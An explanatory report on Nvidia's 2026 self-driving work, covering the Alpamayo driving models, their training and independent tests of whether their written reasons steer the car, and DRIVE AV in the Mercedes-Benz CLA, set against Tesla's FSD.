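# Nvidia and Tesla in self-driving: the January 2026 announcements and what followed

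## What did Nvidia announce in January 2026, and why was it seen as a challenge to Tesla?

Nvidia is a US company that designs computer chips, mainly the processors that most AI developers use to train their models. Tesla is a US carmaker that writes its own driving software and designs the computer that runs it in the car. Tesla has been an Nvidia customer for most of the past decade. On 5 January 2026, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made two announcements about self-driving that much of the press saw as a challenge to Tesla. The first was Alpamayo, a family of AI models that developers of self-driving cars can download, together with a simulator and a collection of driving data. The second was that DRIVE AV, Nvidia's own driving software, would reach US roads in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a saloon.

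Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates along a whole route while the driver watches the road. It works only in Teslas. A Mercedes-Benz with a similar function, running software that other carmakers could also buy, looked like a threat to Tesla's lead. Tesla's shares fell about 4% the next day.

### Two announcements, often told as one

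Alpamayo is a product for engineers, and NVIDIA (2026) listed three parts in its press release. Alpamayo 1 is a model with 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It takes in video and produces a trajectory (the path the car should follow) and a written account of its reasoning. AlpaSim is a simulator for closed-loop tests, in which the model's steering and braking change the video it receives next, as they would on a road. The third part is a dataset of more than 1,700 hours of driving.

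Nvidia wrote that the models serve as teachers for other models "rather than running directly in-vehicle". The terms were narrower than the words "open-source" in the release's headline suggest. Nvidia described Alpamayo 1 as a model for the research community and said future versions would have "options for commercial usage". It also named the carmakers JLR and Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber as "showing interest", which is not a commitment to buy.

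In a separate post about the CLA, Nvidia described DRIVE AV as production software that helps a driver travel between any two addresses, including on city streets, and parks in tight spaces. Mercedes-Benz sells the function as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Huang saying on stage that the car was Nvidia's "first entire stack endeavor". A stack is the full set of layers from the chip up to the software that decides when to turn. Nvidia had long sold carmakers some of those layers, but for the CLA it also supplied the driving software.

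Sources gave different launch dates. Nvidia wrote in its post that the software would be on US roads "by end of this year". According to Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving, ships in Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2026), Huang gave the first quarter of 2026 for the United States, the second for Europe and later in the year for Asia. The Information understood him to mean the first half of the year for both Europe and the United States. Perhaps the earlier dates were for the car and the later one for its most capable software, but Nvidia did not say so.

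The Alpamayo release does not mention Mercedes-Benz, and the CLA post does not mention Alpamayo. Yet within hours most accounts had combined the two. Nvidia contributed to this by describing the CLA in its keynote summary as "the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo" (NVIDIA, 2026). Tesla North's *Nvidia Announces New Self-Driving AI to Rival Tesla FSD* (2026) went further and put Alpamayo "at the core" of DRIVE AV. The Information was more careful and wrote of "tech based on Alpamayo". These statements are compatible with the press release if a smaller model trained from Alpamayo helps to drive the car.

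Any comparison with Tesla should distinguish the downloadable research model, which might help dozens of companies in a few years, from the CLA, a single finished car from one manufacturer that was due within months.

### Who is driving: Level 2, Level 4 and "Level 2++"

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels that matter here differ in who has to watch the road.

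At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human remains the driver and supervises at all times. If the car rolls towards a red light without slowing, the driver has to brake. At Level 4 nobody has to supervise the car within a defined area or set of conditions. The usual example is a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver. If a flooded street blocks its way, it has to find another route or stop safely without help.

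Both FSD and the system in the CLA are Level 2. Alpamayo's stated purpose is to help developers reach Level 4, which is one reason merging the announcements misled people. The BBC's report, as republished by MyJoyOnline, described Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz as working on "a driverless car", but the CLA needs a driver. Nvidia's Level 4 plans were for other projects. Axios reported that the company planned to test a robotaxi service with a partner in 2027, and Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* says the S-Class is intended for driverless rides through Uber.

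Much of the trade coverage, including Leggett (2026) and *Nvidia to launch its AI-based autonomous technology in 2026*, used a third label, "Level 2++". Nvidia also uses it on its page about the partnership, *Mercedes Benz*. SAE has no such category. Companies use the plus signs for Level 2 systems that follow a whole route. An ordinary Level 2 car keeps its lane and its distance on a motorway but leaves the exit to the driver, while a Level 2++ car also takes the exit, turns left at the lights and waits for pedestrians. The driver has the same duty in both cars and bears the same blame if something goes wrong.

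*Nvidia Wants to Take Tesla's Self-Driving Business* (McIntyre, 2026) quotes a New York Times line comparing the Mercedes-Benz system with Tesla's Autopilot. The comparison rather understates the Mercedes system, which is closer to Tesla's FSD, which handles city streets. Tesla gave the name Autopilot to its simpler lane-keeping and cruise-control package.

### How the software drives

Older self-driving software works in stages. When a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, one program detects the cyclist and the van, another predicts where the cyclist will go, and a third plans the car's path around both. Engineers can inspect each stage, but each one passes only a summary to the next. If the detector outputs "cyclist, 12 metres ahead", it leaves out the glance over her shoulder that shows she is about to pull out.

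An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path. Huang called this "camera-in to actuation-out". The glance over the shoulder can now affect the path, if the training footage included enough such glances for the network to learn the pattern. The drawback is that nobody can easily tell why the car braked. Nvidia's DRIVE AV runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional set of programs that acts as a safety check.

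Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in video and text and produces both language and driving actions. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, a network trained only on driving footage may stop because its training included many thousands of red lights but very few officers. A VLA has also learned from text, so it might write that the officer's signal overrides the light and then plot a path across the junction. Only tests can show whether the written reason determines the path.

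The police officer is an example of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. Transport Topics (2026) gave the example of a traffic-light outage. On a commute with 50 junctions, software that handles 99% of junctions correctly will still go wrong about once every two trips on average. That is tolerable, if unpleasant, with a driver supervising, but not in an empty robotaxi. Because each of these situations is rare, more hours of ordinary driving add few new examples of it, which is Nvidia's argument for models that can reason about unfamiliar scenes.

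A model with 10 billion parameters is hard to run on a car's computer, which has to produce a new path many times a second on limited power. Engineers get around this with distillation. They run the large model, called the teacher, on recorded clips of, say, junctions with dead traffic lights, and save the paths it produces. They then train a much smaller model, the student, to produce the same paths from the same video, and install only the student in the car. The student gains some of the teacher's skill and needs much less computing power, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

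### Nvidia, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz before 2026

Electrek's *All new Teslas are equipped with NVIDIA's new Drive PX 2 AI* (2016) reported that Tesla began fitting every new car with an Nvidia DRIVE PX 2 computer in October 2016. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told journalists that the chip was a different Nvidia product, the Titan, and Nvidia corrected him in a blog post. Nvidia supplied the hardware, and Tesla ran its own neural network on it to drive the car.

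That arrangement lasted about two and a half years. On 22 April 2019 Tesla presented its own chip to investors, and Musk called it the best in the world, according to IndustryWeek's *Musk Boasts Tesla Has 'Best Chip in the World'* (2019). Tesla had already switched production to the new boards, starting with the Model S and Model X a month earlier and the Model 3 ten days earlier, according to Musk's remarks in MIT Technology Review's *Tesla says its new self-driving chip will help make its cars autonomous*.

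Nvidia's reply, *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, written by Csongor, disputed Tesla's figures. Tesla had compared its two-chip computer, which ran 144 trillion operations per second, with an Nvidia chip meant for simple driver assistance. Csongor argued that the fair comparison was with Nvidia's self-driving computer, which ran 320 trillion. He also wrote that only Nvidia and Tesla offered that much computing power, and that only Nvidia's was "an open platform that's available for the industry to build on". Nvidia made the same pitch in January 2026, but when Csongor wrote, nearly seven years earlier, it was offering only chips.

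Tesla stopped using Nvidia's chips in its cars but kept using them in its data centres. CleanTechnica's *Nvidia's Self-Driving Vehicle Approach* (2020) reports that Danny Shapiro, a senior Nvidia manager, said the centre where Tesla did all its AI training was based on Nvidia. A January 2026 Bloomberg report, republished as ThePrint's *Nvidia, Tesla chase same self-driving goal via varying paths* (2026), cites Musk as saying that Tesla will have spent a total of roughly $10 billion on Nvidia hardware for training by the end of 2026, and that it would have spent more without its own chips. Tesla states its training capacity in units of an Nvidia chip, the H100. It had more than 230,000 "H100-equivalent" processors across two clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Tesla activates Cortex 2 data center at GigaTexas* (2026). The unit measures computing power, so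 Nvidia did not necessarily make every chip.

Mercedes-Benz partnered with Nvidia as Tesla was moving away from Nvidia's technology. The two companies announced the deal in 2020, and Huang called it the biggest partnership of its kind in the transport industry, according to Shapiro's post *Mercedes-Benz, NVIDIA Partner to Build the World's Most Advanced, Software-Defined Vehicles*. They planned for every next-generation Mercedes-Benz from 2024 to carry Nvidia's computer and software and to drive regular routes from address to address "autonomously". In January 2026, Nvidia announced address-to-address driving for the CLA, but it had yet to arrive in the United States. The product was late and, more importantly, still required human supervision. Because the partnership dated from 2020, the announcement was also not the sudden move against Tesla's business that headlines implied.

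### A rival, an Android or a box of tools

The bluntest headlines presented Nvidia as attacking Tesla directly. Tesla North wrote of an Nvidia AI "to rival Tesla FSD", and Newser titled its article *Nvidia Making Its Move Into Tesla Territory* (2026). Bloomberg was milder and more exact, reporting that Huang's plans had "edged into the terrain" of a major customer. It described Nvidia as an "arms dealer" that sells to the whole industry, while Tesla tries to win with a system it keeps for itself.

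Electrek, a news site about electric cars, saw the announcements as Nvidia's bid to become the "Android of Autonomy". Google lets many phone makers use its Android system, while Apple, the counterpart to Tesla in this comparison, makes both the iPhone and its software. Electrek reasoned that companies that start with Nvidia's free model and simulator will end up buying the Nvidia chips that run them best. This is a persuasive explanation of Nvidia's motive, but the analogy fits DRIVE AV, which carmakers pay for, better than Alpamayo, because Android runs on the phone and Nvidia had said that Alpamayo's models were not meant to run directly in the car.

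SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) disagreed, pointing out that Nvidia was offering Alpamayo as material for carmakers and researchers to adapt, not as a ready-made competitor to FSD. That is right about Alpamayo but doesn't apply to the CLA, which a driver can compare with a Tesla on the same streets. Much of the apparent disagreement between these outlets arises because they were discussing different announcements.

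It is unclear what kind of rival Nvidia could be to Tesla, since it doesn't sell cars. "Tesla wants to sell vehicles. Nvidia wants to sell chips," McIntyre wrote, though he still expected the two to collide. Someone who picks a CLA over a Tesla becomes a Mercedes-Benz customer, and Nvidia earns money from both Mercedes-Benz's cars and Tesla's AI training. Axios' *Nvidia's push to dominate self-driving cars* (2026) reported that Nvidia's automotive business was still tiny beside its AI sales in May 2026. The article described a modular platform from which any carmaker, robotaxi operator or trucking company could take some or all of the parts.

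Nvidia, which sells parts and software, could hurt Tesla without selling cars by making supervised whole-route driving so common that it stops being a reason to choose a Tesla. For this to happen, the technology has to be good enough and carmakers have to want it. They may hesitate. S&P Global's *Nvidia Alpamayo democratizes autonomy and shifts value away from in-house stacks* (2026) described carmakers' dilemma as how to gain a platform's speed and scale without giving up too much control over what sets their cars apart. Nvidia's challenge to Tesla therefore depends partly on what Mercedes-Benz and other carmakers decide.

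## How does Alpamayo work, and what have its tests shown?

Nvidia's researchers describe Alpamayo's design and their own tests of it in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which uses an earlier name for the model released at CES as Alpamayo 1. In those tests, training the model to write reasons for its driving decisions modestly improved its driving. It is much less clear that the car's path depends on those reasons, because researchers outside Nvidia found in 2026 that the planned path often does not follow them.

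### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo treats each moment of driving as a four-part sequence: images, past motion, reasoning and trajectory. It receives the images and past motion, then generates the reasoning and the trajectory. Each part can draw on everything before it.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the code Nvidia released in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. The model takes in the four most recent images from each of four cameras (front, front telephoto, left and right), along with the car's position and heading at 16 moments over the past 1.6 seconds. A vision encoder cuts each image into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. An image 448 pixels wide and 280 high becomes 160 tokens, so 16 images of that size would become 2,560.

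The tokens pass to the backbone, the large central network, which Nvidia calls Cosmos-Reason. It is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Nvidia trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes, then adapted it further to driving. Jeon and colleagues point out that the released version builds on Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The backbone generates a short explanation, for instance that the car should move left because a stopped lorry blocks the right side of the lane. A smaller network, the action decoder, then produces the trajectory as 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds.

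The decoder does not output those points directly. Nvidia's researchers found that noise in the recorded positions made raw points hard to learn from. The decoder therefore gives two numbers for each tenth of a second: the acceleration a, in metres per second squared, and the curvature κ, which measures how sharply the path bends. Fixed equations turn these numbers into positions. For a car with speed v and heading θ, each step of 0.1 seconds works like this:

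- new speed = v + 0.1a
- new heading = θ + 0.1κv + 0.005κa
- new position = old position + 0.05 × (old velocity + new velocity), where velocity combines speed and heading

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a = −2 and κ = 0 slows by 0.2 metres per second in each step. In the first step it covers 0.05 × (10 + 9.8) = 0.99 metres. It stops after 50 steps, or 5 seconds, 25 metres from where it began. The remaining 14 values of a must be zero, or the car would roll backwards.

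If the car holds its speed with κ = 0.02 per metre, its heading changes by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 radians per second, about 11 degrees, and it follows a circle with a radius of 1/0.02 = 50 metres. In 6.4 seconds it turns through about 73 degrees, most of the way round a wide corner. Each position is calculated from the one before, so the points always form a continuous path. A network that output the points directly could put one a metre to the side of its neighbours.

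The decoder produces the 128 numbers using flow matching, a technique related to the methods behind AI image generators. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps towards a sensible plan. In training, the researchers take a number a from a human driver's real trajectory, draw a random number ε, and mix the two as t·a + (1 − t)·ε, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real plan). They give the network the mixture and the scene, and train it to predict a − ε, the shift from the noise to the plan.

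Suppose the driver braked at −2 and the random number was 1. The correct prediction is then a shift of −3. When the model is driving, it takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted shift, so perfect predictions would move the number from 1 to −2. A different random start can lead to a different plan, which is useful when a car could reasonably either pass an obstacle or wait behind it.

### How Nvidia labelled the reasons

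To learn to explain driving, a model needs examples of driving paired with explanations, and Nvidia's researchers found the existing examples poor. Some explanations were general advice to be cautious, with no specific action. Others cited sunny weather or wide roads, which did not affect what the car did. Because labellers had watched the whole clip, they also attributed some decisions to events that happened later.

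Nvidia made its own dataset, Chain of Causation, with 700,000 video segments. The labelling starts from the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the car begins to brake, accelerate or move sideways. A labeller watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists what might matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing and a parked van. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, sees the car slow down, and picks the decision, in this case "yield", from a fixed list of seven entries for speed and eight for direction. Finally, the labeller writes a sentence that links the decision to its cause, such as "the car yields because the pedestrian is about to cross". The sentence omits the van because it didn't affect the decision. Another person checks every label, and auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them.

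People did this for only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, Nvidia used large vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to find the causes in the same two seconds of video. Nvidia also had GPT-5 grade the labels by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on the validity of cause and effect. A model may grade labels from similar models too highly, but GPT-5's grades agreed with human graders' 92% of the time.

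Nobody asked the drivers why they braked, so even a flawless label is only a plausible cause that the labeller inferred from the video. The model learns from these labels to write plausible causes too.

### Training, and the reward for matching words to actions

Nvidia first trains the model to produce trajectories, using recorded driving. For the paper, its researchers used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Outside developers get only the 1,727 hours in the open dataset, which Nvidia says includes synchronised recordings from seven cameras, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and up to ten radars.

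Nvidia then uses supervised fine-tuning on the Chain of Causation data. For each scene, training raises the probability that the model will write the labelled reason and plan the path that the human driver took. Nvidia's researchers acknowledge that a model trained by this kind of imitation may cite objects that are not in the scene, or write one thing and plan another. In one of their examples, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the path it planned had the car stop halfway and stay there.

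Nvidia uses reinforcement learning to correct such faults. The model produces several answers for the same scene, each with a reason and a path, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If three answers score 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4 and only the 7 gains. The score combines three rewards:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model compares the written reason with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points.
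- **Agreement of words with actions.** A program translates the path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compares them with the text. A match in both speed and direction earns 1, anything else 0.
- **Trajectory quality.** The model loses points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

The researchers added the rewards one at a time to a small model with 0.5 billion parameters:

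| Training | Path error | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Agreement of words with actions (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text by 45%, but the planned paths strayed slightly further from the human driver's and matched the text less often. When the researchers also rewarded agreement between text and path, agreement rose to 0.85, 37% above the starting point, and the path error fell. Close encounters fell sharply only with the safety reward.

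These gains are real but somewhat overstated, because the critic and the matching program that supplied the rewards also produced the scores. Even by those scores, the model's words and actions disagreed in about one case in six.

### What the paper's tests found

Nvidia's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 12% in planning accuracy, comes from recorded scenes in which the model plans a path but does not drive it. The model proposes six paths, and the researchers take the one closest to the human driver's path and average the distance between the two over six seconds. This measure is generous because a car in traffic has to choose one path.

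On a set of challenging scenes, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on trajectories had an average gap of 0.994 metres, compared with 0.868 metres when it was also trained on reasons. A version trained to describe its actions but not their causes reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came from describing the actions and the other half from adding the causes. On more ordinary test scenes, training on reasons reduced the gap by 4.8%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

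Increasing the backbone from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters also reduced the error by 11%. More data helped up to a point, but going from 500,000 to 2 million video segments reduced the error by less than 1%. That fits Nvidia's argument that more hours of ordinary driving add little, although the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, which may have stopped the model from making full use of the extra video.

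For closed-loop tests, the researchers used AlpaSim, which rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see as the simulated car departs from the original drive. They picked 75 difficult 20-second scenarios and compared Alpamayo with a model trained on trajectories alone. Alpamayo left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the other model, and had a close encounter with another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. Nvidia summarizes these as reductions of 35% and 25%.

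With 75 scenarios, the 25% reduction in near misses amounts to roughly one fewer, and the margins of error were two to three percentage points either way. The drop in off-road scenarios from about 13 to 8 is better evidence, though the sample is still small. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but the two models scored about the same, 0.87 and 0.86, when close encounters from behind, which were not the simulated car's fault, were left out.

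The choice of decoder seems to have mattered more for that blame-adjusted score. In a separate comparison, in which the models also had route information, the score was 1.27 kilometres with flow matching and 0.59 for a model that wrote out the path token by token. The margins of error were again wide. Flow matching raised the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%.

All the other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements. If Alpamayo braked early for a pedestrian, the car behind would not react. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well Alpamayo negotiates with other drivers, such as when edging into a queue of traffic and relying on someone to make room.

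The researchers reported that the model took 99 milliseconds to go from image to path on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a graphics card for workstations. They gave 100 milliseconds as the typical requirement for driving in real time. Generating 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and generating the path in five flow-matching steps took less than nine. Without the reasoning, the model took 29 milliseconds.

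Developers who downloaded Alpamayo 1 could not expect that speed. z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, the page for a faster adaptation of the model, reports 704 milliseconds for the original on one card of the same type, and 155 after z-lab's optimisation. The released code uses ten steps of flow matching where the paper's timing used five, but that can explain only a little of the gap. Writing text token by token takes most of the time in the released version too, at 78.5% of the running time according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

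Nvidia's team also put the model in a test vehicle, which drove through city streets without human intervention. At one junction the car slowed for a red light, waited, and turned when the light went green, while the model wrote an explanation that matched what the car did. The tests show that the model can control a real car, but the researchers didn't report the distance or the number of drives, so there is no basis for estimating how often it would fail.

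### Do the written reasons steer the car?

The design allows the written reason to influence the path but does not guarantee that it will. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action decoder has access to the backbone's stored results for the whole sequence, including the images, past motion and instructions as well as the written reason. If the written reason is to stop for a pedestrian, the decoder may brake because of that text, because the pedestrian is visible in the images, or because of both. A log in which the text and path agree can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

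While trying to make Alpamayo 1 faster, Jeon and colleagues found indirect evidence that its written reasons may have little effect on its paths. When a developer requests several possible paths, the model normally writes a separate reason for each. The researchers changed it to write one reason and share it among all the paths. This change and better memory handling together cut the delay by up to 69%, and the paths remained about as varied as before. If different reasons led to different paths, sharing one should have made the paths more alike. The evidence is weak because a model's several reasons for one scene may not differ much.

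Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the link directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They ran Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, on 349 recorded driving events. They let the model write its reason, altered the text, and had the decoder plan again from the same images. One alteration changed a move left around a truck on the right to a move right around a truck on the left. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

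In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the planned path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras. Deleting the reason moved the path hardly any more than paraphrasing it did. So a wrong reason can shift the path somewhat, but the model can plan much the same path without one.

Alpamayo 1 was less sensitive to the meaning of the text. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.48 metres, but two other ways of changing the decision moved it by only about 0.1 metres or less. Manalu and colleagues report that Nvidia released Alpamayo 1 after supervised fine-tuning only, while Alpamayo 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. The model that people could download in January therefore lacked the training stage that had tied words to actions in Nvidia's paper. That stage may well explain the stronger link between words and actions in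 version 1.5, but Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* also lists a new backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, which is another possible explanation.

The KAIST team then compared unaltered text with the path generated alongside it. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text describing a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and the path ended on the stated side in 71 of them. For Alpamayo 1, the path matched the text in 59 of 121 scenes. Both results are about what chance would produce. AutoVLA, a driving model from another group, had matching paths in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset.

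This comparison may be too hard on Alpamayo. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the path's sideways position several seconds later, but many of Alpamayo's stated moves are small, temporary nudges around an obstacle. On a road that bends to the right, a car that has moved left around a parked van will still finish on the right. Measuring the shift relative to the lane would be fairer. Nvidia's agreement score of 0.85 came from a closer comparison of text with steering and speed, but Nvidia tested a different, smaller model and scored it with the same program that had assigned the rewards. The true rate for the released models probably lies between the two results.

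In another experiment, the team edited the images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so what the model writes depends on what the cameras record. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, the stated plan switched from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

The problem extends beyond Nvidia. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general vision-language models which objects in a scene affected the car, and what would change if, for instance, a green light had been red. They also had models plan paths for these altered scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models' accuracy on the questions had no statistical relation to their accuracy in planning.

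Learning to write reasons still improved the model's planned paths in Nvidia's tests, perhaps because it trained the backbone to pick out the objects that matter. That benefit could remain even if the decoder made little use of the text. Nvidia went further in its June announcement of a later model, writing that the model provides "the interpretability needed for safety validation and regulatory collaboration". The independent results do not support relying on the text in that way. If a car hits a cyclist and the logged reason is "slow down for the cyclist", an investigator still has to find out why the car did not slow down.

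### Larger teachers and a model for the car

Nvidia kept developing the family through 2026. Alpamayo 1.5 still had about 10 billion parameters but could also follow navigation instructions, work with different numbers of cameras and answer questions about a scene. Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 1 June and released its weights on 4 August under a licence that permits commercial use. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) gives the model's size as 32 billion parameters for the backbone plus about 2 billion for the decoder. Nvidia trained the model on roughly 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million Chain of Causation explanations, about five times as many explanations as for the original paper. It can take input from seven cameras, which cover the sides and rear as well as the front.

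Nvidia published results for these versions on difficult scenes, using the same two kinds of test as in the paper:

| Model | Path error (best of six) | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 1.22 m | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The figures for Alpamayo 1 come from *Alpamayo R1 10B*, a user's copy of Nvidia's model card, and are based on 937 samples and 910 simulated scenes. Nvidia tested the later two models on 1,434 samples and 913 scenes, so only those two are strictly comparable. If the AlpaSim score still measures kilometres between incidents, as it does in the paper, Alpamayo 2 Super had an incident about every 1.5 kilometres. That is far too often for a driverless car, even though the scenes were chosen to be difficult.

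Tripling the number of parameters reduced the path error by five millimetres. The AlpaSim scores of the two later models differ by less than their combined margins of error. The improvement from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, which are the same size, looks much larger. This suggests that the new backbone and reinforcement learning improved the driving more than the extra parameters did.

The larger model did improve on language. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, it scored 79.2, up from 74.2 for version 1.5. On Nvidia's benchmark for reasoning about rare situations, it scored 0.433, up from 0.414, but OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. Nvidia nevertheless wrote in August that Alpamayo 2 Super "ranks first across all autonomous driving benchmarks evaluated by NVIDIA", which its own results table contradicts. GPT-5.5 might write better explanations for a driving model to learn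 from, though it can't replace one.

Alongside Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia introduced AlpaGym, which moves reinforcement learning into the AlpaSim simulator. In the original method, the model planned once for a recorded scene and received a score. AlpaGym instead trains the model in closed loop, over many consecutive decisions. According to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, AlpaGym can also simulate traffic that reacts to the car, which the paper's 75 scenarios lacked.

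None of these models is suited to a car's computer. Alpamayo 2 Super used more than 70 gigabytes of memory in Nvidia's test on a data-centre chip, and Nvidia's *LLM Info* describes the family as teacher models that run in the cloud. On 10 November 2026, however, Nvidia introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model that runs on its in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor.

Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a finished path. A car at 120 km/h covers 5.3 to 6.3 metres in that time. It would cover 3.3 metres in the 99 milliseconds that Nvidia's researchers had reported on a workstation card, and more than 23 metres in the 704 milliseconds that z-lab measured for the original release. Alpamayo 2 Edge therefore misses the 100-millisecond requirement that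 Nvidia's researchers had named. The delay is not necessarily dangerous, because the car can keep following its previous path until the new one is ready. A human driver who needs a full second to react travels 33 metres at 120 km/h before touching the brake.

Shrinking a model can damage both its driving and its explanations. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Edge in AlpaGym to improve its driving, and reported a 48.9% improvement in simulation over the best version without that training. To assess the explanations, it built AlpaJudge, a model that scores written reasons, and calibrated it against human judgements. One variant compares a reason with a reference answer, and another scores it without one. Nvidia uses the scores to evaluate models, choose training examples and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. AlpaJudge grades the reasoning, so a high score does not show that the car acted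 on it.

Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves time by writing a reason only when it needs one. On a clear, straight road, it can plan the path without writing any text. The KAIST results suggest that skipping the reason may do little harm to driving quality, since deleting it barely changed Alpamayo 1.5's path. But engineers will have no written explanation for much of an ordinary drive.

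## What software drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and how well does it drive?

In the United States and Europe, the CLA's system for driving whole routes uses DRIVE AV, Nvidia's production software. The car does not run any of the Alpamayo models that Nvidia has released, though Nvidia may have used Alpamayo to train the network that drives the car. Journalists who tried the system in San Francisco in November 2026 were mostly impressed. But their drives were short and hosted by Mercedes-Benz, and the system was still not on general sale in the United States.

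### Does the car run Alpamayo?

Huang suggested in his CES keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, that Alpamayo drives the CLA. He described self-driving technology as a set of layers, with the car at the bottom and the AI models near the top. He said that Alpamayo was the model layer in the Mercedes-Benz project and that Nvidia would keep updating the car with new versions of it.

In its press release that day, however, NVIDIA presented them as teacher models for the software that runs in the car. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reported that smaller versions of them would eventually run in the car.

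The hardware also supports the press release. NVIDIA (2026) states in an August fact sheet that the 10-billion-parameter models need a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The much smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge runs on Nvidia's Thor car computer, but Huang said on stage that the CLA uses Orin, the generation before Thor. So Nvidia has not yet released an Alpamayo model meant for the CLA's computer.

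The remaining possibility is that the car runs an unpublished student model. Huang used "Alpamayo stack" to mean the whole AI half of the car's software, so he may have been using the name for a group of related networks, some of them private. Hogan likewise wrote in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, a November review for the car site InsideEVs, that Nvidia's Alpamayo stack handles the basic driving. In a post about the CLA's safety award, NVIDIA wrote that using the Alpamayo models with DRIVE AV's safety software gives extra protection, but did not say that the CLA combines them. These accounts don't include the size of the car's network or the name of the model used to train it.

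Alpamayo and the CLA's software probably derive in part from the same earlier work, since Nvidia built both and trained both on human driving and simulated scenes. But the CLA runs a different model, so Alpamayo's test results don't show how well the car drives. Those results include Nvidia's 12% improvement in planning and KAIST's finding that the written reasons often fail to match the path.

### One system drives and another checks it

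DRIVE AV runs two complete driving systems at the same time, the end-to-end network and a conventional system that works in stages, so engineers can trace its decisions. Huang said a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. When the evaluator has high confidence in the network's handling of a scene, the network drives. Otherwise, control passes to the conventional system, which Huang called simpler and safer.

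Other accounts give the conventional system a more active role. heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* says that the network generates ideas for driving and the conventional system checks them. Hogan writes that the network has to obey a layer of fixed rules called Halos. Nvidia uses that name more broadly, for the safety system on which it built the conventional software.

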